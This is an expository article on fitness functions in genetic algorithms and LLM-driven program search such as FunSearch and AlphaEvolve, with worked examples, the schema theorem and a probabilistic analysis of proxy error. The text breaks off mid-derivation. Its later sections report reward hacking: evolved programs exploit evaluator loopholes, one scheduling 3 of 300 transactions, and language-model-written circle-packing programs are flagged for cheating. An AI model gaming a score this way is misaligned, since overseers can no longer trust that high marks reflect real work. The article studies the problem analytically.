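# Fitness functions in genetic algorithms: why success must be formally defined, and what happens when it cannot be

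## How a genetic algorithm works and where fitness enters

A genetic algorithm is a search method, loosely modelled on biological evolution, that keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates them to make the next generation. Engineers and scientists use it when there are too many possible solutions to try one by one and no known formula for finding the best one. It is one of several evolutionary search methods, which all alternate between variation and selection but differ in what they vary and how. All of them need a rule for deciding which candidates reproduce. A genetic algorithm bases this rule on a fitness function, a procedure that takes a candidate and returns a score. For some tasks the function takes one line of code, but for others, such as holding a good conversation, it is unclear whether anyone can write one.

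### The loop

The programmer must first choose an encoding, a way of writing each candidate as a string of symbols. In terms borrowed from biology, the string is the genotype and the thing it stands for is the phenotype. The classic alphabet is zeros and ones. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) point out in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* that other alphabets work too, and that in the branch called genetic programming the genotype is a sequence or tree of computer instructions. The algorithm then goes as follows.

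1. Generate a first population, usually at random, so that the starting points spread widely over the possible candidates.
2. Evaluate every candidate: decode its string and compute its fitness.
3. Select parents, giving the fitter candidates a better chance.
4. Cross the parents over in pairs. In the simplest version this means cutting both strings at the same place and swapping the tails.
5. Mutate the offspring by changing a symbol here and there at random.
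6. Replace the old population with the offspring and return to the evaluation step, until some candidate reaches a target or the allotted number of generations runs out.

Crossover and mutation go ahead without any regard to quality. Fitness enters at evaluation and takes effect at selection.

A fitness function is a map f: C → ℝ from the set C of candidates to the real numbers, where f(a) > f(b) means that a counts as better than b. *Genetic Algorithms*, a handbook chapter by Reeves, splits the calculation into three stages. One function decodes the string into the variables of the original problem, the problem's own objective function measures how good those variables are, and a last function, which must always rise or always fall, converts the measurement into fitness. The conversion is useful when lower measurements are better. A delivery firm wants short routes, so its fitness function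 might return the negative of the route's length.

The evaluator is the program that runs a candidate and computes its fitness. It can be a trivial program or a simulation that takes hours.

### One generation by hand

A standard teaching example comes from David Goldberg, whose 1989 textbook did much to spread the method. TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a handout from an American high school, works through it in full. The task is to find the whole number x between 0 and 31 that maximizes f(x) = x². The answer is obviously 31, which makes it easy to follow what the algorithm does. Each candidate x is written as a five-digit binary number, and the first population consists of four candidates chosen at random.

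| String | x | f(x) = x² | Share of total | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14% | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49% | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5% | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 31% | 1 |

The scores sum to 1170. The algorithm here uses roulette-wheel selection, which gives each string a slice of an imaginary wheel in proportion to its score and spins the wheel once for each place among the parents. Over many repetitions, 11000 would average 1.97 copies, its score of 576 divided by the population's mean of 292.5, and 01000 would average 0.22. The four spins in the trace came close to these averages, giving 11000 two places and 01000 none.

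Crossover then pairs the string 01101 with one copy of 11000 and cuts both after the fourth digit. Swapping their last digits produces 01100 (12) and 11001 (25). The other copy of 11000 is paired with 10011 and the cut falls after the second digit, so swapping the last three digits produces 11011 (27) and 10000 (16). The new scores are 144, 625, 729 and 256. The total has risen from 1170 to 1754, the mean from 292.5 to 438.5, and the best score from 576 to 729.

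But crossover made as many bad children as good ones. 12 and 16 are each lower than both of their parents, while 25 and 27 are each higher. Selection in the next round has to separate the good from the bad.

If a mutation flips the third digit of 11011, the result is 11111, or 31, which has the best possible score, 961. Flipping the first digit instead would give 01011, or 11, which scores 121. The trace includes no mutation, and its second round of selection happens to drop 01100, the only string with a 1 in the third position. Crossover can only recombine digits that members already have in each position, so from then on only mutation could lead to 11111. In the next generation, the mean score rises to 585, but the best candidate is still 27.

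The score is the only part of the algorithm that defines "better", and x² favours large numbers. If we replace x² with (31 − x)² and keep the same strings, wheel, crossover and mutation, the four original strings score 324, 49, 529 and 144. The string 01000, which died out under x², now takes about half of the wheel, while 11000, which had the largest share, takes less than 5%.

### Breeding, natural selection and the origin of the method

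The comparison with natural evolution can mislead, because a genetic algorithm calculates fitness before reproduction and uses it to select which candidates reproduce. Selective breeding works in a similar way. A dairy farmer who wants more milk measures what each cow gives and breeds from the best. In the wild, nobody chooses a trait or measures it. Animals that survive and mate leave offspring, and the others leave none. A biologist who assigns an animal a fitness is describing that outcome after the fact.

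On this view a genetic algorithm is closer to the farm than to the forest, and the literature mostly agrees. Reeves gives the selective breeding of plants and animals as the original analogy. Vié and colleagues draw the line in terms of what is explicit: natural evolution leaves the criteria of fitness implicit in the struggle to survive and reproduce, whereas most genetic algorithms state them in a function. (Most, because some simulations of artificial life do let their creatures simply live or die.)

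John Holland, who invented the method, admired organisms for coming by their abilities through the "apparently undirected mechanism of evolution and natural selection". In *Genetic Algorithms*, a 1992 article for *Scientific American*, he wrote that the method appeals to programmers because they don't have to specify all the features of a problem in advance. This is true of the solution, but the programmer still has to specify the aim. In the x² example, somebody had to write down x², though nobody had to tell the algorithm that the answer consists of five ones or that the leftmost digit is worth more than the rest.

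Holland was interested in adaptation generally, and the 1975 book that founded the field, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gave optimisation a fairly small place. Related work had begun earlier. In 1960s Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the evolution strategy, and in the United States Hans Bremermann, Lawrence Fogel and others worked on evolutionary programming. These schemes relied on mutation and selection, and Holland's distinctive addition was recombination. Holland's students turned the field towards optimisation. Kenneth De Jong's doctoral thesis, also of 1975, was the first thorough study of how well the algorithm optimises, and Goldberg, another student, followed with a prize-winning thesis on gas pipelines and then the textbook. De Jong later cautioned, as Reeves reports, that genetic algorithms are not really function optimisers and that the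 emphasis on optimisation may be misplaced. Most users still apply them to optimisation, where the fitness function is the statement of the problem.

### When the candidates are programs

The best-known recent descendants of genetic algorithms keep the same loop, but the candidates are computer programs and a large language model mutates them.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published at the end of 2023, established the pattern. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that many mathematical problems are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. The user supplies a function named "evaluate", which scores a candidate solution, and an initial program, which can be trivial. The system draws two programs from its database, favouring high scorers, sorts them from worse to better, and prompts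 the language model to write the next in the series. It then runs the result. It discards programs that crash, exceed their time or memory limits, or give invalid output, and stores the rest in the database with their scores.

One of their test problems is to find the largest possible "cap set", a collection of points on a certain kind of grid, no three of which lie in a line. A fixed piece of code builds the set one point at a time, always adding the allowed point with the highest priority, and the search evolves only the function that assigns the priorities. It starts from a function that gives every point the same priority. The score is the number of points in the finished set, which a computer can count.

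FunSearch divides its population into separate "islands" that evolve independently, so that the whole population doesn't converge on one mediocre solution. From time to time it clears the worse half of the islands and restocks each with a copy of a top program from one of the survivors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe this as a genetic algorithm approach. It has no exact counterpart to crossover, but showing the model two parents at once probably has some of the same effect, since the model can find what they have in common and combine it.

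Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines and needed on the order of a million samples from its language model. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the newer system evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, partly because it uses stronger models and gives them more context. Its evaluations can run for hours, whereas FunSearch's had to finish in about twenty minutes, and it can optimize several scores at once.

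Users give AlphaEvolve three things, which Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list as follows:

- a problem statement, in ordinary language, which goes into the model's prompt;
- an initial program, typically a naive solution, from which the evolution starts;
- an evaluation function, which scores every candidate on measures the user has chosen and which AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

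AlphaEvolve then draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The language model returns a set of edits, which AlphaEvolve applies to the parent to make a child program. The evaluator runs the child, and AlphaEvolve stores it in the database with its results.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes such mutations as modifications that respect the syntax of the code and draw on the logic of the parent programs and any expert advice from the user. Unlike random digit flips, these mutations are not entirely blind to quality, because the model is given the problem statement and generates edits intended as improvements. Survival still depends on the evaluator, which the paper calls the system's "fitness function". This is a deterministic piece of code that runs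 each program and assigns it a number, and the higher-scoring programs form the basis of later ones.

A tutorial from Google Cloud shows how little code an evaluator can need. The task is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The initial program puts one circle in the middle and the others in two rings around it. The evaluator runs each candidate program and returns the sum of the radii. If circles overlap or extend outside the square, it returns minus infinity and a description of the error, which is passed back to the model. Markers in the file show which part the model may rewrite, and the scoring code is outside that part.

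Google has sold AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026. The customer supplies a starting program and a deterministic script that tests and scores the candidates (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The user still defines success, as in Holland's book half a century ago, although the variation now comes from a machine that can write software.

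### The goal and its stand-in

With the circles, the score and the aim are the same thing, but usually they differ. The intended goal is what the experimenter wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and a proxy is a measurable quantity used as fitness in place of that goal. The online retailer Coolblue, a customer that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, wants to have the right goods in stock. The fitness it gave AlphaEvolve measured error in demand forecasts, combining the first 7 days with the full 28 and adding a strict penalty for forecasting too little. Those choices are sensible, but a different penalty would have produced a different forecaster.

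Even mathematicians, whose aims are very precise, seldom write the right measure on the first try. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They concluded that users typically cannot fully describe their objective in advance, and work it out by running an experiment, examining the results and revising the specification.

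## What selection requires of a fitness measure

A genetic algorithm will run with any function that returns a number, even a random one, but the search will make progress only if the function meets further conditions. A computer must be able to calculate it without a person's help, quickly enough to repeat the calculation thousands of times, and the same candidate should get about the same score each time. The scores must rank candidates, reflect partial as well as complete success, and rise as candidates get closer to the intended goal.

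### Scoring thousands of candidates

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve on three open mathematical problems. Each run typically lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. A mathematician who spent one minute on each candidate would need 83 hours for a single run, and Bérczi made about ten runs per problem.

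Even when a computer evaluates the candidates, evaluation usually takes most of the computing time. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, therefore count only evaluations when measuring how much computation a search needs. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on each AlphaEvolve candidate, which would come to half a million hours for 5,000 candidates. Users can reduce this total by arranging their tests in order of difficulty, so that only candidates that do well on the easy tests go on to the hard ones.

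*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 113 mathematical problems, mostly unsolved, whose answers a machine can easily check. The benchmark is designed to avoid human review, which usually limits how many answers can be assessed. Its programs compare a proposed formula with a known numerical value to as many as 20 digits, or check that a construction has the required properties or beats the published record. The team identified six new results this way, three from each of two OpenAI models. One rule was hard to automate because mathematicians don't agree on what counts as a "closed-form" formula, so the team listed the permitted operations and has a language model look for violations.

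Repeatability matters because selection favors the highest scores. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the evaluator adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 3.2 points above the true value, and the algorithm will breed from a candidate that was merely lucky. Averaging repeated evaluations shrinks the error only with the square root of their number, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 evaluations per candidate.

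A repeatable score can also depend on an arbitrary detail of the test case. Mathematicians number the points of a graph (a network of points and links) only for convenience, but a program may evolve to work for one numbering and fail for the rest. To prevent this, Bérczi's evaluators typically relabel each test case at random several times and score the program on the worst result, or something close to it.

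### Order is enough

A fitness measure does not have to be quantitative in the sense that a score of 20 means twice as good as a score of 10. Roulette-wheel selection does treat scores that way, however, because it gives out chances in proportion to them. The four strings from the x² example, which stand for 13, 24, 8 and 19, rank the same whether they are scored with x, x², x⁴ or x² + 1000, but the wheel gives them quite different chances under each function.

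| x | Wheel, x | Wheel, x² | Wheel, x⁴ | Wheel, x² + 1000 | Tournament, any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 38% | 49% | 67% | 30% | 50% |
| 19 | 30% | 31% | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| 13 | 20% | 14% | 6% | 23% | 17% |
| 8 | 13% | 5% | 1% | 21% | 0% |

Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, two different strings in the table's case, and makes the fittest a parent. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (White, 2014) describes a variant in which a biased coin sometimes lets the weaker candidate win. Rank selection sorts the whole population by fitness and gives each rank a fixed chance of becoming a parent. Neither method uses the size of the difference between two scores.

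Any order-preserving change to f therefore leaves these methods unaffected. If g is strictly increasing, then g(f(a)) > g(f(b)) exactly when f(a) > f(b), so every comparison has the same winner. With the same random numbers, the algorithm will produce the same strings in every generation.

*The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) distinguishes fitness in the biologist's sense, the rate at which a type reproduces, from the score that the programmer defined. Under roulette-wheel selection, the two are proportional. Under tournament selection, reproduction depends on a candidate's rank in the current population, so the same candidate can reproduce often in one population and rarely in the next.

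The programmer can therefore set the selection pressure, meaning how strongly reproduction favours the top-scoring candidates, without changing the scores. If three of the four strings entered each tournament instead of two, the best string would win 75% of the time.

So a fitness measure only needs to determine which of two candidates is better. This is a much weaker requirement than assigning a score, and people can often meet it when they can't score the candidates. A listener may be sure that one melody is better than another without knowing how many points either deserves. But the comparisons have to be consistent with each other.

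Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A function f that represented these preferences would need f(A) > f(B), f(B) > f(C) and f(C) > f(A). Together these imply f(A) > f(A), which is impossible. Changing the scale doesn't help, because the contradiction depends only on the order of the values.

Majority votes can produce circles like this even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one listener ranks three melodies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three listeners prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

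A tournament would still run on such votes, since it needs only the winner of each comparison. But a search that holds A would replace it with C, then C with B, then B with A, and be back where it started after three apparent improvements. One remedy is to count each melody's wins against a fixed set of rivals, which always yields a number. Here each of the three melodies wins once, so they all get the same score, and the majority's preference within each pair is lost. For a finite set of candidates in which every pair has a winner, cycles like this are the only obstacle to defining f. If there are none, one can list the candidates from worst to best and let f be the position in the list.

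### Partial credit

A measure can rank candidates and still give the search almost no guidance. Suppose the task is to find one particular string of 20 binary digits, and we compare two ways of scoring candidates.

First, let fitness be the number of correct digits. A very simple algorithm can solve this. It starts from a random string and at each step makes a copy, flipping each of the n digits with probability 1/n. It keeps the copy if the score is at least as high as before. If i digits are still wrong, the chance that the copy corrects exactly one of them and leaves all the others alone is

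i · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least i/(e·n),

where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most e·n/i steps. Adding up the waits from i = n down to i = 1 gives a bound of e·n·Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 20, Hₙ is about 3.598, and the bound is about 196 evaluations. The true average is lower, since a random string usually has about half its digits right to begin with.

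If only the perfect string scores, a blind search that never repeats itself will try about 524,000 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings on average. The mutate-and-keep algorithm does no better, because all the imperfect strings score the same and it accepts every change. The gap between the two kinds of score widens quickly with length. At 40 digits, the bound for the graded score is about 465 evaluations, while blind search needs about 550 billion on average.

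Researchers often illustrate the difference with a fitness landscape, in which similar candidates lie close together and height represents fitness. Counting correct digits produces a slope that leads to the answer from anywhere, while the all-or-nothing score produces a flat plain with a single spike at the answer.

Mitchell and colleagues studied a landscape between these extremes. Their strings have 64 digits in eight blocks of eight, and a block scores 8 points if all its digits are ones and 0 otherwise. Their mutate-and-keep algorithm flips one random digit at a time. It takes about 301 evaluations to complete a single block, slightly more than 2⁸, and later blocks take longer because many mutations fall on blocks already complete. They calculated 6,549 evaluations for the whole string and measured 6,179 over 200 runs. The same reasoning gives the other two figures below, which are n·Hₙ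 when each digit counts and slightly more than 2ⁿ when only the whole string counts.

| What earns points on a 64-digit string | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Each correct digit | at most 304 |
| Each complete block of eight | 6,179 |
| Only the complete string | more than 18 billion billion |

A genetic algorithm may still make poor use of a graded score. Mitchell and colleagues had expected this landscape to suit crossover, which could combine complete blocks from different parents, but their genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations, ten times as many as the simpler method. One cause was what they call hitchhiking. Once a string completed a block, its high score made it spread rapidly through the population, along with the zeros elsewhere in the string. When they lowered the selection pressure by making the reward for each step small, and doubled the length of the string,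 the genetic algorithm reached the intermediate stages much faster than the simpler method, but neither solved the whole problem within a million evaluations.

Users of AlphaEvolve spend much effort on partial credit. One of Bérczi's problems, Rota's basis conjecture, concerns a square grid of vectors in which every row is a basis, a minimal set from which one can build all the other vectors. The conjecture is that one can always reorder the vectors within each row to make every column a basis too. Complete successes were so rare that Bérczi added credit for each valid column. Bérczi reports that without such intermediate rewards, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the evaluator.

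Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar choice when they looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each touching all the others. Counting the cylinders that touch would score two that narrowly miss each other no higher than two that are far apart. Since cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, the researchers had AlphaEvolve minimize the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs. They report that this continuous score made the search faster and more successful, but they don't quantify the gain. In two hours the error fell to about 10⁻²³, small enough for mathematicians to turn the result into a proof by known techniques. Earlier researchers needed about four months of computing for one solution and one month for another, but they proved their solutions exact.

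Partial credit depends on a guess about which failures are close to success, and the guess can be wrong. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of points in the plane that contain no convex polygon with k corners. They scored each set by how many of these polygons it contained, and for every k up to 8 AlphaEvolve found sets of 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points with only one. For k from 4 to 6, mathematicians have proved that every set of this size contains at least one, so a score of zero was impossible.

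### The schema theorem

Holland tried to describe mathematically what selection does with fitness. His schema theorem concerns patterns of zeros, ones and asterisks, where an asterisk matches either digit. The pattern, or schema, 1***1 matches all eight five-digit strings that begin and end with 1. For a genetic algorithm with roulette-wheel selection, crossover at a single cut and random mutation, the version that White gives is

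E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · [f(H, t) / f̄(t)] · [1 − p·d(H)/(ℓ − 1)] · (1 − q)^o(H)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- H is the schema, and m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match it. E stands for the expected value, so the left side is the average number of matches in the next generation.
- f(H, t) is the average fitness of the matching strings, and f̄(t) is the average fitness of the whole population.
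- ℓ is the length of the strings, d(H) is the distance between the first and last fixed digits of the schema, and p is the probability that crossover takes place. The second bracket allows for cuts that break up the schema.
- o(H) is the number of fixed digits, and q is the probability that mutation flips any given digit. The last factor is the chance that mutation spares all the fixed digits.

In the x² example, two of the four strings match 1****, and their average score is 468.5, against 292.5 for the population. Crossover cannot break up a single fixed digit, and there was no mutation. The theorem therefore gives at least 2 × 468.5/292.5, or about 3.2, matches on average, and the trace had three.

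The schema 1***1 is less typical. Its only match, 10011, has an above-average score, but every possible cut falls between the two fixed digits, so the second bracket is zero and the theorem guarantees no matches in the next generation. Two strings in that generation do match, 11001 and 11011, because crossover happened to create them. The formula is an inequality because Holland counted only the schemata that crossover destroys, not those it creates.

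The ratio f(H, t)/f̄(t) is the only part of the formula that depends on the problem. The rest depends on the schema's shape and the programmer's settings. The fitness function alone therefore determines which schemata are above average and multiply, and which are below average and die out. If all strings score the same, the ratio is always 1 and schemata spread only by chance.

The main criticism of the schema theorem is that it doesn't explain why genetic algorithms work, although many researchers thought for years that it did. In Altenberg's words, the theorem "has no implications for how well a GA is performing". It holds even if the encoding assigns strings to solutions at random, and nobody would expect the algorithm to beat random search then. Altenberg imagines a population that has already found the one good string in an otherwise flat landscape. Short patterns from this string will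 spread, as the theorem predicts, but crossing it with other strings will mostly produce more bad ones.

Altenberg argues that the effectiveness of selection depends on whether fit parents tend to have fit offspring. He shows this with a result from the biologist George Price. For any level of fitness, the share of the next generation above that level equals the share that parents would produce without selection, plus the covariance between the parents' relative fitness and the share of their own offspring above the level. If the covariance is zero, selecting fitter parents does not increase the share of offspring above that level.

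White reports other objections, that the theorem predicts only one generation ahead and that a schema's average fitness changes as selection alters the population. Later versions, many by Riccardo Poli, replace the inequality with an exact equation and address much of this criticism. The exact versions also undermined a popular reading of the theorem, that genetic algorithms build solutions mainly from short patterns with few fixed digits. In *Schemata as Building Blocks*, Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre found no general preference for such patterns, and in some conditions a preference for large ones.

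### No free lunch

If everything depends on how offspring resemble their parents, one might still hope for a search method that does better than the others on average. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that there is none. For any two search algorithms a and b,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where the sums run over all possible fitness functions f, m is the number of different candidates evaluated, and d is the sequence of scores that the algorithm obtains. Averaged over all fitness functions, every algorithm has the same chance of obtaining any given sequence. A method that climbs towards higher scores does no better than one that moves towards lower scores, or than random search.

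For example, if there are three candidates and each can score 0 or 1, there are eight possible fitness functions. If the first candidate an algorithm tries scores 1, four of those functions remain possible. Each of the other candidates scores 1 under two of them and 0 under the other two, so the first result doesn't help the algorithm choose what to try next.

The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It covers only finite sets of candidates and scores, though this is a minor restriction on a digital computer. It counts only evaluations of new candidates, so it does not apply to differences in running time or to evaluations wasted on revisiting old ones. Most importantly, it gives equal weight to every possible fitness function, and nearly all of these are tables of arbitrary numbers in which similar candidates have unrelated scores, which nobody tries to optimize. Wolpert and Macready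 stress that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems people give it. In a later paper, *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, they conclude that beating random search requires knowledge of the particular problem.

That knowledge can enter through the fitness function, the encoding or the way the algorithm varies its candidates. In AlphaEvolve, much of it comes from the language model and the user's prompt. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets, collections of points in a finite geometry, and its first results fell well short of the best known. When they repeated the experiment and told the system what size was possible, without saying how to achieve it, it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known size to within the usual margin.

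### Scoring the right thing

A fitness measure can reward the wrong thing even if it is automatic, quick to compute, repeatable and finely graded. Georgiev and colleagues give an example using a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 16, 25 and 36, so the instruction to cover every n had no effect on which programs survived. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but its results for other values of n were only sometimes optimal.

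Few experimenters can test a proxy by comparing it directly with the result they care about. Novikov and colleagues could when they used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The score came from a simulator that replayed past workloads. They checked the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, introduced it throughout the company, and measured again. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise stand idle, in line with the simulation.

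### What a good measure buys

When a measure meets all these conditions, the results can be impressive. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

One improvement was a larger set of points on a 64 × 64 grid in which no three form an isosceles triangle (three evenly spaced points on a line count as one). The previous record was 110 points. The researchers who set it suspected that 112 was possible, because the best known set on a 32 × 32 grid had 56 points and the maximum often doubles when the side of the grid doubles. They had searched for such a set for many months without success. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, with advice from Georgiev and colleagues that good sets are nearly symmetrical and have most of their points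 near the edge. On the 100 × 100 grid, it raised the record from 160 to 164.

Similar successes have followed in other fields where a computer can do the scoring. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In an electricity grid problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. A logistics company used AlphaEvolve to shorten its routes by about 10%.

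A program can compute a score for each of these tasks. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is its need for an automated evaluator, and that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside its scope. The system can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity, but they had not optimized it for this. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score is not smooth enough to improve in small steps, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

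It is less clear how much of the success is due to evolution. A strong language model might do nearly as well if it wrote many programs from scratch and the evaluator picked the best. Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model the same initial program every time. On two mathematical tasks, this did clearly worse than the full system with the same amount of computation.

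*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) reports a result less favourable to evolution. Researchers usually compare search with and without evolution at equal numbers of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so it uses far more tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The team at IBM Research analysed 600 runs across three evolutionary systems and five tasks. Each new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens with evolution and between 4,000 and 6,000 without. On average, evolution used nearly six times as many tokens per attempt.

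When Oved and colleagues gave evolution and fresh attempts the same number of tokens, evolution did at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and slightly worse in one of those 12. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. The team attributes this larger lead to the many successive improvements the task allows, so that editing a good program keeps making it better. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt is almost as good.

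These figures probably understate the value of evolution somewhat. There were only enough independent programs to compare against about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution was still improving at that point, while independent sampling had largely levelled off. The main comparison also used a single small model. A second model gave the same split on the two mathematical tasks, and results from a third showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model. Even so, the result seriously challenges claims based on equal numbers of programs. It is sensible to check whether repeated editing helps on a task before using it.

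Independent sampling still needs a fitness measure to pick the best of thousands of programs. In one task, the goal was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scored about five times as high as the best independently sampled one, but Oved and colleagues found that it had scheduled only three transactions. It was an exploit, a candidate that scores high on the proxy without serving the intended goal. Once they required every program to schedule all 300, the advantage fell to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same trick.

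## Why selection finds the gap between the measure and the goal

The search that scheduled three database transactions instead of 300 found that loophole without being instructed to look for one. Selection keeps whatever scores highest, and a candidate can score high because it is good or because the measure overrates it. Probability theory shows how the balance between these two causes shifts as a search grows.

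### How much of a high score is real

Write a candidate's score as P = T + E, where P is the proxy, T is the true quality and E is the error, meaning everything in the score that doesn't reflect quality. Suppose that T and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances σ_T² and σ_E². We want E[T | P], the quality to expect from a candidate that scores P. (With brackets, E means the expected value.)

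For normal variables, the best estimate of T is a fixed multiple of the score, bP. What remains, T − bP, must be uncorrelated with P, since otherwise the score would still help to predict it. This gives Cov(T, P) = b · Var(P). Because T and E are independent, Cov(T, P) = σ_T² and Var(P) = σ_T² + σ_E², so

E[T | P] = P · σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²).

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, half of any score is quality on average. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates therefore scores about 4.6, of which about 2.3 is quality. Selecting directly on quality would have yielded a quality of about 3.24.

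Errors of this kind do little harm. The formula shrinks every score in the same proportion, so the top scorer still has the highest expected quality, and a larger search still finds better candidates. The top scorer among 10,000 has an average quality of 2.7. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3.0 in a single test with an error variance of 1, while another averages 2.5 over nine such tests, which cuts the variance to 1/9. The second candidate has the higher expected quality, 2.25 compared with 1.5, despite its lower score.

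The assumption that quality and error are independent matters more. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows them to be correlated. If quality has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the share of a high score that is real is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which reduces to the formula above when c = 0. This share can be negative if errors vary more than quality does and the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less quality.

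### Rare exploits in large searches

Normal errors are seldom extreme, but a flaw in an evaluator can produce extreme errors. Most candidates don't trigger the flaw, but the few that do gain many points. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, with a true quality of −2 and 10 extra points on its score, and the rest are as before. An exploit then scores about 8, so it nearly always wins when present. The chance that n candidates include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

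| Candidates | Chance of an exploit | Average top score | Average quality of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5 | −2.0 |

Every row of the table uses the same measure, and the top score rises with the number of candidates. The winner's quality peaks at around 70 candidates and then falls. With 1,000 candidates, the winner is on average worse than a candidate picked at random. An experimenter who tested the measure on ten candidates would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a run of 5,000, typical for AlphaEvolve, would include an exploit more than 99% of the time.

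Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about a simpler kind of search, in which a language model writes many answers and a scorer keeps the best. The chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces one and how many answers it writes. Wahi also notes that even a large scoring error can be harmless. For example, if the evaluator adds the same constant to every score, the ranking doesn't change.

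Exploits may be more common than one in 1,000 when a language model writes the candidates. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had OpenAI models evolve programs to pack 26 circles into a square, and had another model check each program for cheating. It flagged 8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs in one set-up and 17% in another, but none of a smaller model's. At 8%, ten candidates would include at least one exploit more than half the time. The figures are rough because the experiment covers one task with two runs per set-up, but they suggest that a stronger model can make a flawed evaluator less safe.

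### What inheritance adds

So far the candidates have been independent draws. In a genetic algorithm they have offspring, so the source of an error in the score matters. If a candidate was lucky in a noisy test, its offspring don't inherit the luck. But an exploit is part of the candidate's string or code, so offspring that keep this part also keep the high score. Altenberg's condition for effective selection, that fit parents tend to have fit offspring, can therefore hold for exploits as well as for real solutions.

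Takeover time is the usual measure of how fast a winner spreads. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection until copies of the best candidate fill a population that began with a single copy. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, estimated it for tournament selection with s candidates per tournament.

An ordinary candidate can win a tournament only if all s entrants are ordinary. If Q is the ordinary candidates' share of the population, their share in the next generation is therefore Qˢ, and after t generations the exponent is sᵗ. With one exploit among n candidates, Q starts at 1 − 1/n. Takeover is complete but for one candidate when Q has fallen to 1/n, which requires

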